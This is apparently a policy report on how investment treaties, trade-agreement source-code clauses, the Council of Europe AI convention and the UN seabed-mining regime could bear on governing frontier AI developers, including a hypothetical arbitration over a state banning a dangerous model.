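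In 2016 the tribunal accepted that it could hear the counterclaim, because the treaty between Spain and Argentina let either side bring a dispute. It also rejected the idea that international law can never bind companies. But it held that the human right to water obliges states, not companies, to provide water. The business's promise to do so came from its concession contract and was a matter of Argentine law. The tribunal suggested that a company might have a duty under international law not to destroy people's access to a right, but Argentina had not accused Urbaser of that. On Urbaser's own claim, the tribunal found that Argentina had treated it unfairly in one respect but awarded no money.

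Ecuador did better by relying on its own law. Burlington, an American oil company, and Perenco, a French one, had worked two oil blocks in the Amazon together. Tribunals in separate cases found that Ecuador had unlawfully expropriated their rights. Ecuador counterclaimed for polluted soil and groundwater under its environmental law, which made oil operators liable without proof of fault. Burlington had agreed to let its tribunal decide the counterclaims.

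| Case | Company's award against Ecuador | Ecuador's award on its counterclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Burlington (2017) | About $380 million | About $42 million |
| Perenco (2019) | About $449 million | About $54 million |

Ecuador had asked for more than $2 billion. Still, the two cases show that investment tribunals can inspect environmental damage, apply local law and make a company pay. The duty came from Ecuador's legislation, and the treaty supplied only the forum.

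Also, a state can bring a counterclaim only after the company has sued. Van der Ploeg (2024), in *Fairness as Balance*, points out that market states can't start a treaty case against an investor, and that people whom an investor has harmed have no standing. Ecuador could use these tribunals against Burlington and Perenco only because the companies had brought claims, and the people living near the wells could not use them at all.

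### Duties in newer treaties

States could solve part of the problem by writing duties for investors into the treaties. Morocco and Nigeria went unusually far in a treaty they signed in 2016. Under its terms, investors must assess the environmental impact of their projects, uphold human rights and core labour standards, and refrain from corruption. If an investor's decisions lead to significant damage, injury or death in the market state, victims can sue it in the courts of its home state. This right to sue matters most in practice, because the company's money and managers are likely to be in its home state. But the two states had not brought the treaty into force years after signing it.

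Van der Ploeg counts at least three dozen investment treaties that place duties directly on investors. Most of these duties are less demanding than those in the Morocco–Nigeria treaty. Several treaties signed by Azerbaijan require investors to report information about their operations, and a southern African protocol requires them to obey local law. According to UNCTAD, about 9% of treaties signed since 2011 have provisions on responsible investment that are addressed to investors.

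A treaty duty to obey local law can matter when a company brings a claim, even though the company already had to obey that law. In 2014 a tribunal found that Indonesia had treated Hesham Al-Warraq, a Saudi bank shareholder, unfairly in criminal proceedings. The treaty also required investors to obey local law and not to harm the public interest. The tribunal found that Al-Warraq had broken that duty in his conduct at the bank, so it refused him compensation. A state could write a similar condition for AI developers, so that a company that hid a dangerous capability from regulators would lose its right to claim. The condition would punish only companies that wanted to claim, so it could supplement ordinary penalties but not replace them.

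### What states got out of the treaties

Investment treaties have done very well on the first test of a treaty's success, which is whether states join and stay. Almost every country has at least one, and governments signed 44 more agreements in 2025. But governments have become more cautious about what they promise. Only 62% of the agreements signed since 2021 protect investors in the traditional way, compared with 98% of those signed up to 2010. In 42% of the recent agreements, only states can bring disputes.

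States had also terminated at least 600 treaties by the end of 2025. India and Indonesia cancelled dozens, and members of the European Union jointly ended about 130 treaties among themselves. The most prominent departures have been from the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects investors in coal, oil, gas and electricity. Italy left in 2016. France, Germany, Poland, Spain, the Netherlands, Britain and the European Union have followed, mostly because they feared claims over their climate policies.

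A state that unilaterally withdraws from an investment treaty is usually still bound by a survival or "sunset" clause, which protects existing investments for another ten to twenty years. The Energy Charter Treaty's clause lasts twenty years. It allowed Rockhopper, a British oil company, to sue Italy in 2017, a year after the country's withdrawal took effect, over Italy's ban on drilling near its coast. Rockhopper won about €190 million in 2022, but an ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 because one arbitrator had not disclosed past criminal proceedings against him. Investors brought three more cases under the treaty in 2025.

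Sunset clauses make sense for investments such as power stations, which take decades to earn back their cost. Few investors would rely on a promise that the government could cancel the following year. The case is weaker for AI developers, who replace their chips and models every few years. If a state granted a developer treaty rights with a twenty-year sunset clause in 2026, it would bind itself into the late 2040s based on what it knew about AI at the time. States can agree to cancel a sunset clause, as the EU members did when they ended their treaties with one another, though investors may dispute their power to do so.

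Compliance is harder to measure, since governments often pay or settle quietly. Russia, Spain and Venezuela have left large awards unpaid. Mehranvar and Johnson cite an award of about $50 billion against Russia, made in 2014 to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, who have been pursuing Russian assets ever since. Refusing to pay would hurt small states with ships, bank accounts and creditors abroad much more.

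The treaties' main purpose was to attract foreign investment, but they have done little to increase it. In *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (2021), the economists Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki pooled 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and concluded that the treaties' effect on investment was small enough to treat as zero. Their method corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results, which had made the treaties look more effective than they were.

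An average near zero could hide effects in some countries or industries. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in these studies, because states often sign treaties with countries whose companies are already arriving. Even so, a large effect should have shown up in 74 studies. Brazil attracted a great deal of foreign investment for decades without bringing any treaty with investor-state arbitration into force. A government that wants data centres therefore has little reason to think it must offer such a treaty to get them.

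The treaties were also meant to keep investment disputes from becoming quarrels between governments. Without them, a company whose factory a foreign government had seized would ask its own government to apply pressure, and in the nineteenth century that government sometimes sent gunboats. Arbitration gives both governments a reason to stay out, but a 2018 study of American diplomacy by Geoffrey Gertz and colleagues found no sign that US officials intervened less often when a treaty covered the dispute.

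### Is the one-sidedness a fault?

Vaughan Lowe, a British international lawyer, has defended the one-sided design. In a passage that Van der Ploeg quotes, he wrote that complaining about it is "like criticizing a screwdriver for only being useful for attaching screws". The market state can already make laws for the company, tax, license and fine it, and imprison its managers, so it doesn't need a treaty to gain power over a business on its territory. The foreign company needs protection from that power because it has no vote and may face hostile judges. A treaty that repeated the company's duties under local law would add little.

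Defenders can also point to human rights treaties, which are just as one-sided. A prisoner can take a European government to the European Court of Human Rights, but the government can't sue the prisoner there. Few people consider this unfair, since the government has its own police and courts. Companies can use the same court, and in 2014 it ordered Russia to pay Yukos's shareholders almost €1.9 billion. On this view, treaties give people and companies rights against states because states already have power over them.

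This is a good argument when the rights-holder is weak and the state is capable, as with the prisoner, but it fits much less well when a multinational company holds rights against a poor state. Philip Morris could choose among subsidiaries in several countries to find a useful treaty, and it outspent Uruguay on lawyers. The human rights comparison is also incomplete, because applicants to the European Court must normally try their national courts first, while most investors need not.

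A state can control a company through its own law only if it has competent regulators and the company keeps assets within reach. An investor with an ICSID award can try to collect it in any member country, but no comparable treaty obliges foreign courts to collect a regulator's fine. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court found Chevron liable for oil pollution in the Amazon, and the damages were eventually set at about $9.5 billion. Chevron had no significant assets left in Ecuador, and the plaintiffs failed to collect elsewhere. The case also shows that foreign companies sometimes need protection from local courts. An American judge found that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud and bribery, and an investment tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2018.

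Mehranvar and Johnson add that the states where most investors are based help to maintain the imbalance. These states are allowed to tell a tribunal how they interpret their own treaties, but they mostly stay silent when one of their companies is suing. Investors seem to win more often under treaties where their home state stays silent. Johnson works for a law firm that represents states in such cases, and the pattern could have other causes. Still, it's plausible that a tribunal reads a treaty more broadly when the investor's home state doesn't urge restraint.

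Van der Ploeg makes a different objection, which applies even if the market state is strong. Lowe's argument treats the government as though it represented everyone in the country. But a government may want a mine or a data centre that the people living beside it don't want, and it may not want to enforce its own laws against the investor. The treaty then protects the company, while the people harmed have no forum in which to bring a claim. She draws on the philosopher John Rawls to suggest that unequal rights need to benefit everyone affected. Attracting investment was supposed to be that benefit, so the evidence on investment flows matters to the moral argument as well as the economic one.

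Lowe's defence would work well for China or the United States when a foreign AI company sells there, since either government can discipline almost any firm on its territory. Most other governments have less power over frontier developers, whose managers, money and model weights are mostly elsewhere. If states give developers rights that developers can enforce abroad, they should make developers' duties enforceable abroad too, as Morocco and Nigeria tried to do for investors.

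### If a state shuts down a model

Suppose an American developer owns a data centre in a small state, and an investment treaty between the two countries allows arbitration. The small state's regulator finds that the developer's newest model helps users break into bank networks and orders the company to stop running it. The company keeps the building and the chips and can still run its other models.

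The company would first have to show that it has an investment in the country, and the data centre clearly counts. If it had only served local customers from computers abroad, it might have no claim, since most treaties protect only investments in the state's own territory. If the country had no treaty with the United States, the company could hold the data centre through a subsidiary in a country that does have a treaty with the state. But as Philip Morris's failed claim against Australia showed, it would have to arrange this before a dispute was foreseeable.

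A claim for expropriation would probably fail. A tribunal that followed the reasoning in Uruguay's case would look at the whole business, and a data centre full of working chips is still valuable without one model. The company would have a better case if the state had seized the model weights or closed the data centre.

The company would do better to claim unfair treatment, especially if the regulator had acted without giving reasons or a hearing. A market state should avoid sending letters like the one the US government sent Anthropic in June 2026, which gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not have used an investment treaty against that order, because these treaties protect companies only from foreign governments. A minister's written assurance that the company could run its models freely for ten years would also help its claim. If the assurance were part of a contract,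 the company might invoke an umbrella clause.

The company could also claim discrimination if a local competitor's model had the same capabilities and remained available. Test results on rival models, like those Anthropic published after the June suspension, would be useful evidence. If the regulator demanded to see the model's source code, the company might invoke trade rules that protect source code.

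The state would invoke its police powers in reply. It would have to show that it acted in good faith to protect the public, that it treated comparable models alike, and that its order was proportionate to the danger. An order that named the capability, cited test results and allowed the company to return with better safeguards would be much easier to defend than an indefinite ban.

It is unclear how far the tribunal would defer to the regulator. In Uruguay's case, the WHO submitted evidence and the tribunal relied heavily on the tobacco convention. IISD doubts that tribunals would be as deferential where the science is less settled and no international framework exists, and both conditions apply to frontier AI in 2026. An AI treaty that set out when a model is too dangerous to run would therefore help states defend their orders. It might help even if the company's home state had not joined,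 since the tribunal in Uruguay's case used the tobacco convention although Switzerland, the company's home state, had never ratified it.

The investment treaty might also contain a defence. According to UNCTAD, 75% of the agreements signed from 2021 to 2025 have an exception for good-faith measures in the public interest. But 85% of the treaties in force date from 2010 or earlier. Some treaties also have an exception for essential security, but tribunals apply it unpredictably. In 2011 India cancelled a contract for satellite spectrum, partly because its armed forces needed it, it said. Two tribunals later judged this decision under different treaties. One accepted the security defence for about 60% of the spectrum, and the other rejected it entirely.

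If the model had already caused losses at local banks, the state could try a counterclaim. Burlington and Perenco suggest that it would need a domestic law, passed before the harm occurred, that made developers liable for such losses. They also suggest that the tribunal could hear the counterclaim only if a treaty or an agreement with the company allowed it.

If the company won, the tribunal would almost certainly award it money and leave the ban in place. The amount could still worry a small government, because tribunals often base compensation on lost future profits, and a frontier model may be expected to earn far more than the seven cigarette varieties. A government facing such a claim, and several million dollars in legal fees even if it won, might leave the model running.

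The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in 2016, removed this pressure for tobacco by letting each member block investor claims against its tobacco control measures. The parties to an AI treaty could agree on a similar rule for safety orders. The rule would be of little use unless it covered the investment treaties they had already signed with one another.

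## Treaty rules on AI already written: protected source code and the Council of Europe convention

A regulator may want to inspect a model's software before ordering a company to stop running the model. Some trade agreements limit its power to inspect by forbidding governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of selling in their market. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a convention in 2024 that is meant to protect people from harm by AI systems. The main dispute in the negotiations was how far it should apply to private companies.

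### What the source-code clauses forbid

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada in force since 2020, protects source code. Global Affairs Canada publishes the text under the agreement's Canadian name, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. If software belongs to a person or company from another party, a government may not require access to its source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using it. The ban also covers any algorithm "expressed in that source code". The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", which describes almost anything a computer does.

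As an exception, regulators and courts can require a company to preserve its code and hand it over for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they guard against leaks.

The CPTPP, a trade agreement among twelve countries including Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, has a similar clause in Article 14.17. The clause covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure, and does not mention algorithms. A chatbot with millions of users is presumably mass-market. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, probably isn't, so the more dangerous version of the model would have less protection. But Article 14.17 lacks the USMCA's express exception for regulators. A regulator seeking the code of mass-market software would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for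 measures necessary to protect human life or health.

The source code clauses in the USMCA and the CPTPP protect only companies from other member countries. Under the USMCA, the United States can demand OpenAI's source code, but Canada and Mexico can't. Neither clause protects Chinese developers. The CPTPP clause gives American developers little protection because the United States never joined, although a subsidiary in a member country might qualify if it owned the software. So for frontier AI, the USMCA clause mainly restrains Canada and Mexico, and a 2019 agreement between the United States and Japan restrains Japan.

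### Would pre-release evaluation breach them?

Several proposed AI treaties would make developers open their models to outside evaluation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes audits of every model above a set amount of training compute. The audits would also cover the developer's security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If Canada required such an audit before an American company could sell a model there, the audit would be a condition of sale, which Article 19.16 covers. Whether the article would allow the audit depends on whether the auditors need source code.

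Evaluators can often look for a dangerous capability without seeing the source code, by giving the model tasks and studying its answers. They need access to the model for this, and neither clause forbids a government from requiring that access.

Auditors might also want the model's weights, for instance to find out how easily someone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Neither agreement defines "source code", but the term ordinarily means text that people write and can read. Training produces the weights, and people can't read them as they read code, so they probably fall outside both clauses.

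A developer could reply that the clauses exist to stop governments from extracting trade secrets, and that the weights are its most valuable secret. It could also argue that the weights are part of an algorithm, because a model computes each answer by a defined sequence of steps. But the USMCA protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and developers store weights in separate files. No panel appears to have ruled on whether the clauses cover weights. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the agreement's current review, which suggests that the answer is not obvious.

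The programs that train and run a model are source code on any reading, and a security audit may well need to examine them. For such an audit, the Canadian government would need the exception for regulators. *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that the exception is too narrow because it applies only to a specific investigation, and so allows redress only after someone has documented harm. A regulator may also struggle to justify an investigation if it can't see the code first.

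This reading seems too pessimistic. The exception also covers inspections and examinations, which regulators in other industries routinely carry out before a product goes on sale, and an examination of one named model looks specific enough. Canada could probably copy Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. A rule requiring every developer to deposit its code with the government, whether or not anyone planned to examine it, would be harder to defend.

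Public Citizen's objection that the clause limits independent audits is stronger. The exception permits disclosure to a regulatory body of a USMCA party, but not to a private auditing firm or a safety institute from a country outside the agreement. Excluding those institutes would be a problem for the network that Scholefield and colleagues propose. Canada might avoid this restriction by appointing the auditors to act on its regulator's behalf, as the Commission can under the AI Act. Neither clause affects voluntary access, such as the independent evaluation that companies promised in the Paris Call.

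Tech Policy Press' *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code* compares such clauses to a treaty that would let drug companies sell a new medicine without disclosing its formula or test data. The comparison works better for ordinary software than for frontier models, whose code reveals little about what they can do. Article 19.16 does not protect test results, which reveal much more. But according to the same article, a clause the United States proposed at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2019 defined algorithms so broadly that it covered descriptions of them. A developer might have used that definition to withhold technical documentation as well as code.

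Both trade agreements also have a security exception, which lets a party take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security. The phrase "it considers" leaves most of the judgement to that party. Canada could plausibly invoke the exception for a model that can break into bank networks. It would be a poor basis for routine testing of every model, because the exception loses credibility if governments use it for everything.

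An AI treaty could avoid most of these problems by stating that its inspection rules prevail over source-code clauses. That would settle the matter between states that had joined both agreements, but it would not help Canada against the United States if the United States stayed out of the AI treaty.

### Washington's changes of mind

The United States was the main promoter of source-code clauses until October 2023, when the Biden administration withdrew its support for them in the WTO talks on electronic commerce. It also stopped supporting rules on the free flow of data across borders, and said that governments needed room to debate how to regulate technology. The text that WTO negotiators published in July 2024 contains no source-code clause, but the United States still did not endorse it.

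Critics of the technology companies had wanted this for years. Public Citizen, which opposes the digital trade rules, describes them as the work of industry lobbyists who hoped to block domestic regulation before legislators acted. Companies obviously had an interest in the clauses, and the governments that accepted them did so before most people had heard of large language models.

The change of policy at the WTO did not alter the USMCA. The second Trump administration has since gone back to asking trading partners for promises not to demand source code. In an October 2025 trade agreement, Malaysia agreed not to require American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. The USMCA's joint review in 2026 gave all three governments a chance to change Article 19.16. As of July, ICPA had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in any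 published government text.

### Rights that a company must ask its government to enforce

If Canada demanded OpenAI's source code in breach of Article 19.16 of the USMCA, only the United States, not OpenAI, could bring a case, by requesting an arbitration panel under the treaty's procedure for disputes between governments. If Canada lost and did not comply, the United States could suspend trade benefits of equivalent value, usually by raising tariffs. The CPTPP works in much the same way. A company might have a separate claim under an investment treaty, through investor-state arbitration, but it would have to show that the demand breached an obligation in that treaty.

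No government appears to have brought a dispute under either source-code clause. This could be because governments comply, or because few have wanted to read a foreign company's code.

A company without a claim of its own can still lobby its government. ICPA reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, wants the USMCA review to address Canadian laws on streaming and online news and Mexican rules on cloud computing in finance. Lobbying can work without a ruling. In August 2024 the United States requested formal USMCA consultations over a Canadian tax on large digital companies. The dispute never reached a decision, but Canada dropped the tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

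So a right that belongs to the home state can help a company a lot if that state is powerful and sympathetic, but very little otherwise. Such a right also leaves governments freer to change the rules. The United States could agree with Canada to exempt AI evaluations from Article 19.16 without asking any developer. It could also leave the whole USMCA on six months' notice, and no sunset clause would keep its obligations in force afterwards.

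### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe's (2024) convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, places its duties on states. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights. Other articles cover matters such as privacy, discrimination, transparency and accountability, mostly in a sentence or two each.

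Article 16 contains the provisions closest to frontier safety. Parties must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Parties must also consider whether to ban certain uses. Article 14 requires them to ensure that information about systems that significantly affect human rights reaches the bodies authorised to see it, and that affected people can complain to an authority.

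A state could meet these duties without demanding source code, so Canada and the United States, which have signed the convention, could ratify it and still honour the USMCA. If either made developers disclose their code under Article 14, it would have to rely on the USMCA's exception for regulators.

The convention has large exclusions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the "understanding" that these activities respect international law. It excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights. A developer could therefore train a model and study it for months before most of the convention applied, which would be too late if the danger lies in the training or in the theft of the weights. The parties must still exchange information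 about significant risks that arise in research, which might give other governments some warning.

### The dispute over private companies

Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention, the convention applies in full to companies acting on behalf of a public authority. For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

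Early drafts of the convention covered public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. A new draft in July 2023 removed both provisions. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the dispute over covering companies from interviews with participants. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. The United States wanted it to cover only public authorities and their contractors, with a right to opt in. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

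Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and the president could regulate federal agencies much more easily than private companies, so American officials said they could sign the convention only with an opt-in. The United States was an observer on the committee and had no vote, but the other governments badly wanted its signature.

The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly because governments such as China's would then have to accept limits on surveillance before they could join. The Commission had no mandate from EU members to agree, and the convention excluded national security.

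Companies influenced the outcome less than one might expect. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but according to Hoxtell they said little because they realised early that the convention would create no direct duties for them. Their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Campaign groups pushed harder but had no better access, because governments excluded everyone else from the drafting group.

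### A fair bargain?

Campaigners said that most of the risk comes from systems that private companies design and use, so a convention that lets governments exempt them fails to address the main problem. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". Hoxtell agrees that the exemptions will probably make the convention less effective.

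The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* describes the same clause more favourably, as one that regulates the private sector and gives states two ways to do it. The text partly supports this. Parties "shall" address the risks from private companies, so doing nothing would be a breach, and calling the clause an opt-in understates that obligation. But the convention's explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government could cite promises its developers had already made and claim to have complied.

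The first declarations show how much room states have in dealing with private actors. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, which already binds companies that sell AI systems in Europe. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which its declaration does not specify.

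Supporters think this flexibility is a strength. Igor Filkov, North Macedonia's justice minister, welcomed it because states can fit the measures to their own legal systems, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Hoxtell adds that broad principles stay relevant longer than technical rules, and cites the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, still relevant after more than two decades. European officials accepted a weaker text to get more countries to join, and they risked little by doing so because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless.

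That bargain has gone badly so far. According to Hoxtell, the negotiators weakened the clause on companies largely to bring in the United States, which signed on the first day but is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. The other parties can't easily strengthen the clause, because all of them must accept any amendment. The concession may still be worth something, since a later American government might ratify, and Britain, Canada and Japan also wanted the flexibility.

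### Signed by many, ratified by one

By 23 October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

The convention is therefore not in force, despite some claims to the contrary. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU doesn't count toward those three because it isn't a member state. The convention would enter into force more than three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified in early December 2026, it could not have entered into force before April 2027.

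The delay has ordinary causes, such as parliamentary votes and legal checks. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) also reports a less flattering explanation from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs gets credit for supporting human rights, while ratification would help bring about a conference of the parties that could examine its conduct. Signatories already have a duty to avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose, but a breach would be hard to prove because that purpose is so general.

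If the convention enters into force, enforcement will be mild. Each party must report to the conference within two years and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it can't order a party to act. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, so none can force another before a tribunal. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

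### Which is easier to enforce?

| | Source-code clauses | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "No Party shall require" access to code | Parties "shall adopt or maintain" measures, often "as appropriate" |
| Who can complain | The company's home state | Another party |
| Forum | A panel whose ruling binds both states | Negotiation, or discussion in the conference |
| Remedy | Suspension of trade benefits | None beyond recommendations |
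| In force | CPTPP since 2018, USMCA since 2020 | No, as of October 2026 |
| Known disputes | None | None possible yet |

On paper, the companies' protection is much easier to enforce. Even within the USMCA's digital trade chapter, governments flatly promise not to demand source code, but under Article 19.15 they need only "endeavor" to encourage companies to manage their cybersecurity risks.

In practice the gap is smaller than for investment treaties, because a developer has no remedy under the trade agreements if its government won't act. National law can also give the convention's duties force. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. That is a more immediate threat to the developer than a trade panel is to Canada. But the EU passed the act before it ratified the convention and would have the law without it. Hoxtell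 notes that national judges and the European Court of Human Rights could also use the convention to interpret rights that people already have. Someone harmed by an AI system would gain little from the convention in a state that ratified it but has neither a law like the AI Act nor a court that could use the convention in this way.

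## Deep-sea mining: exclusive rights with duties attached

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ties a company's rights to its duties. Under Part XI, a company can obtain the exclusive right to explore or mine part of the deep seabed, but only through a contract that also requires it to report on its work and protect the sea. An international body can fine a company that breaks the contract. Some trade agreements protect companies' source code, and the Council of Europe convention places duties on states, but neither makes a company's rights depend on duties in this way.

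Part XI covers "the Area", the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The convention makes the Area and its minerals the common heritage of mankind, so no state may claim any of it and no company may take minerals from it except under Part XI. Most companies want to mine polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Vast numbers of them lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

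### From sponsor to contract

A company first needs sponsorship from a party to the convention, usually the state where it has its legal seat. If another party or its nationals effectively control the company, that party must also sponsor it, but this rule has had little effect in practice. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, is the only sponsor of Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), which belongs to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company.

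The company then applies to the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, whose members are the 172 parties to the convention. It submits a plan of work and, for nodules, pays a fee of $500,000. If it wants new ground, it must offer an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half for developing countries or for a mining company of its own, which so far exists mostly in legal documents. NORI could apply for reserved ground because Nauru sponsored it. The Authority's Council of 36 member states decides on applications with advice from a commission of experts.

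An exploration contract for nodules lasts 15 years and can cover 75,000 square kilometres, about the size of Panama. No other contractor may explore for nodules there, and the holder has priority if it later applies to mine. In return, the holder must study the local environment, train people from developing countries, allow inspectors aboard its ships, pay an annual charge and report every year. The International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviewed 30 such reports on work done in 2025 (*Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session*).

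The Authority can fine a contractor in proportion to the breach. It can suspend or end a contract only for "serious, persistent and wilful" violations that continue despite warnings, or if the contractor ignores a binding judgment. Except in an environmental emergency, it must give the contractor a reasonable chance to go to court before any penalty takes effect.

The court is the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. Either side of a contract can bring a claim there, whereas in investment treaty arbitration a state can usually only bring a counterclaim after an investor sues. Every party to the convention must enforce the Chamber's decisions like judgments of its own highest court. So if the Authority won a case against a contractor, it could collect the money abroad, which national regulators often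 can't do. People harmed by mining have no access to the Chamber and must sue in national courts.

On paper, the duties are therefore about as enforceable as the rights, but the Authority has so far supervised only exploration. It has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, and no company has yet applied to it for permission to mine, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Its members have been drafting mining rules since 2014, but their 2026 assembly ended without agreement on them.

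### What a sponsor owes

Nauru wanted to know how much its sponsorship of NORI could cost, and it told the Authority that it could not afford to pay for a serious mining accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the Council asked the Chamber for an advisory opinion, which the judges gave unanimously in February 2011.

The Chamber held that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence in making the company comply. The state needs laws and a way to enforce them, and a contract with the company is not enough. The care required depends on the risk, so mining calls for more than prospecting, and the standard can rise as scientists learn more. The state also has duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach, making sure the company assesses its environmental impact, and letting victims claim compensation in its courts.

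Most of these duties apply equally to rich and poor sponsors. The Chamber feared that companies would otherwise set up subsidiaries in the countries with the weakest rules, creating "sponsoring States of convenience" like shipping's flags of convenience.

A sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and this failure caused the damage. The Chamber rejected strict liability, which would have made a sponsor pay even if it had met those duties, because the convention expressly excuses a sponsor that has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance. It also found no basis for making the sponsor cover any damages the company could not pay.

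This was good news for Nauru, which could limit its exposure by passing an adequate law and enforcing it. But a mining subsidiary may own little besides its contract, and if it causes more damage than it can pay for and its sponsor has been diligent, victims bear part of the loss. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority create a trust fund to cover such losses. Draft mining rules provide for a fund, but states have not adopted them.

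A similar gap could arise with AI, because a large enough accident could bankrupt even a frontier developer.

### The price of bringing in the industrial states

The original Part XI placed heavier duties on companies. If the Authority's own mining company could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, contractors had to supply theirs on fair commercial terms. This duty was to last until ten years after the Authority's company began commercial production. Contractors also faced limits on output and an annual fee of $1 million. A later conference could have changed the system without the consent of every party.

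The United States voted against the convention in 1982. Britain and West Germany did not sign it, and Japan and France signed but did not ratify. By November 1993 the convention had the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force, but nearly all came from developing countries, few of which had companies able to mine the deep sea.

In July 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote Part XI. It removed the duty to transfer technology, the output limits and the annual $1 million fee. It also reserved a Council seat for the state that then had the largest economy, the United States. By the end of 1997, Germany, Japan, France, Britain, China and Russia had all joined. President Clinton sent the package to the Senate, which has never approved it.

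The concessions probably brought in most of the industrial states, which wanted the convention for its rules on navigation and fishing and had objected mainly to its seabed rules. Developing countries gave up less than it might seem, since metal prices had fallen and mining looked decades away. They also kept the reserved areas and a claim to a share of future revenue.

The states that had the technology would not hand it over as a condition of joining. If an AI treaty required developers to share model weights or training methods with an international body, the United States and China would probably object even more strongly, because AI also has military uses. They might more easily accept a fee or a promise of access to finished models. The 1994 negotiators weakened their text partly to win American ratification, as the negotiators of the Council of Europe convention did thirty years later.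 The United States ratified neither, but the 1994 negotiators did persuade nearly every other industrial power to join.

### The Metals Company turns to Washington

The Metals Company holds two of the Authority's contracts, one through NORI and one through Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), a subsidiary that Tonga sponsors. RNZ (2025) reports that the company had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025 for permission to mine, although the mining rules were unfinished. It relied on a clause in the 1994 agreement that requires the Council to consider an application if the rules are not complete within two years of a sponsor's request for them. Nauru had made that request in 2021.

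In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. Days later, a new American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied for an American mining permit under a 1980 law that Congress passed as a stopgap while states negotiated the convention.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues these permits, changed its rules in January 2026 so that companies could apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time. TMC USA applied the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of this area overlaps with NORI's and TOML's areas, so one corporate group was seeking rights to the same seabed under two legal systems.

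NOAA told Alberts and Alegría that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which states may exercise with "reasonable regard" for others. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this. The United States never accepted Part XI, so its critics have to argue that the ban on unilateral mining has become customary law, which binds non-parties too. That is plausible because so many states have joined the convention, but no court has decided the question.

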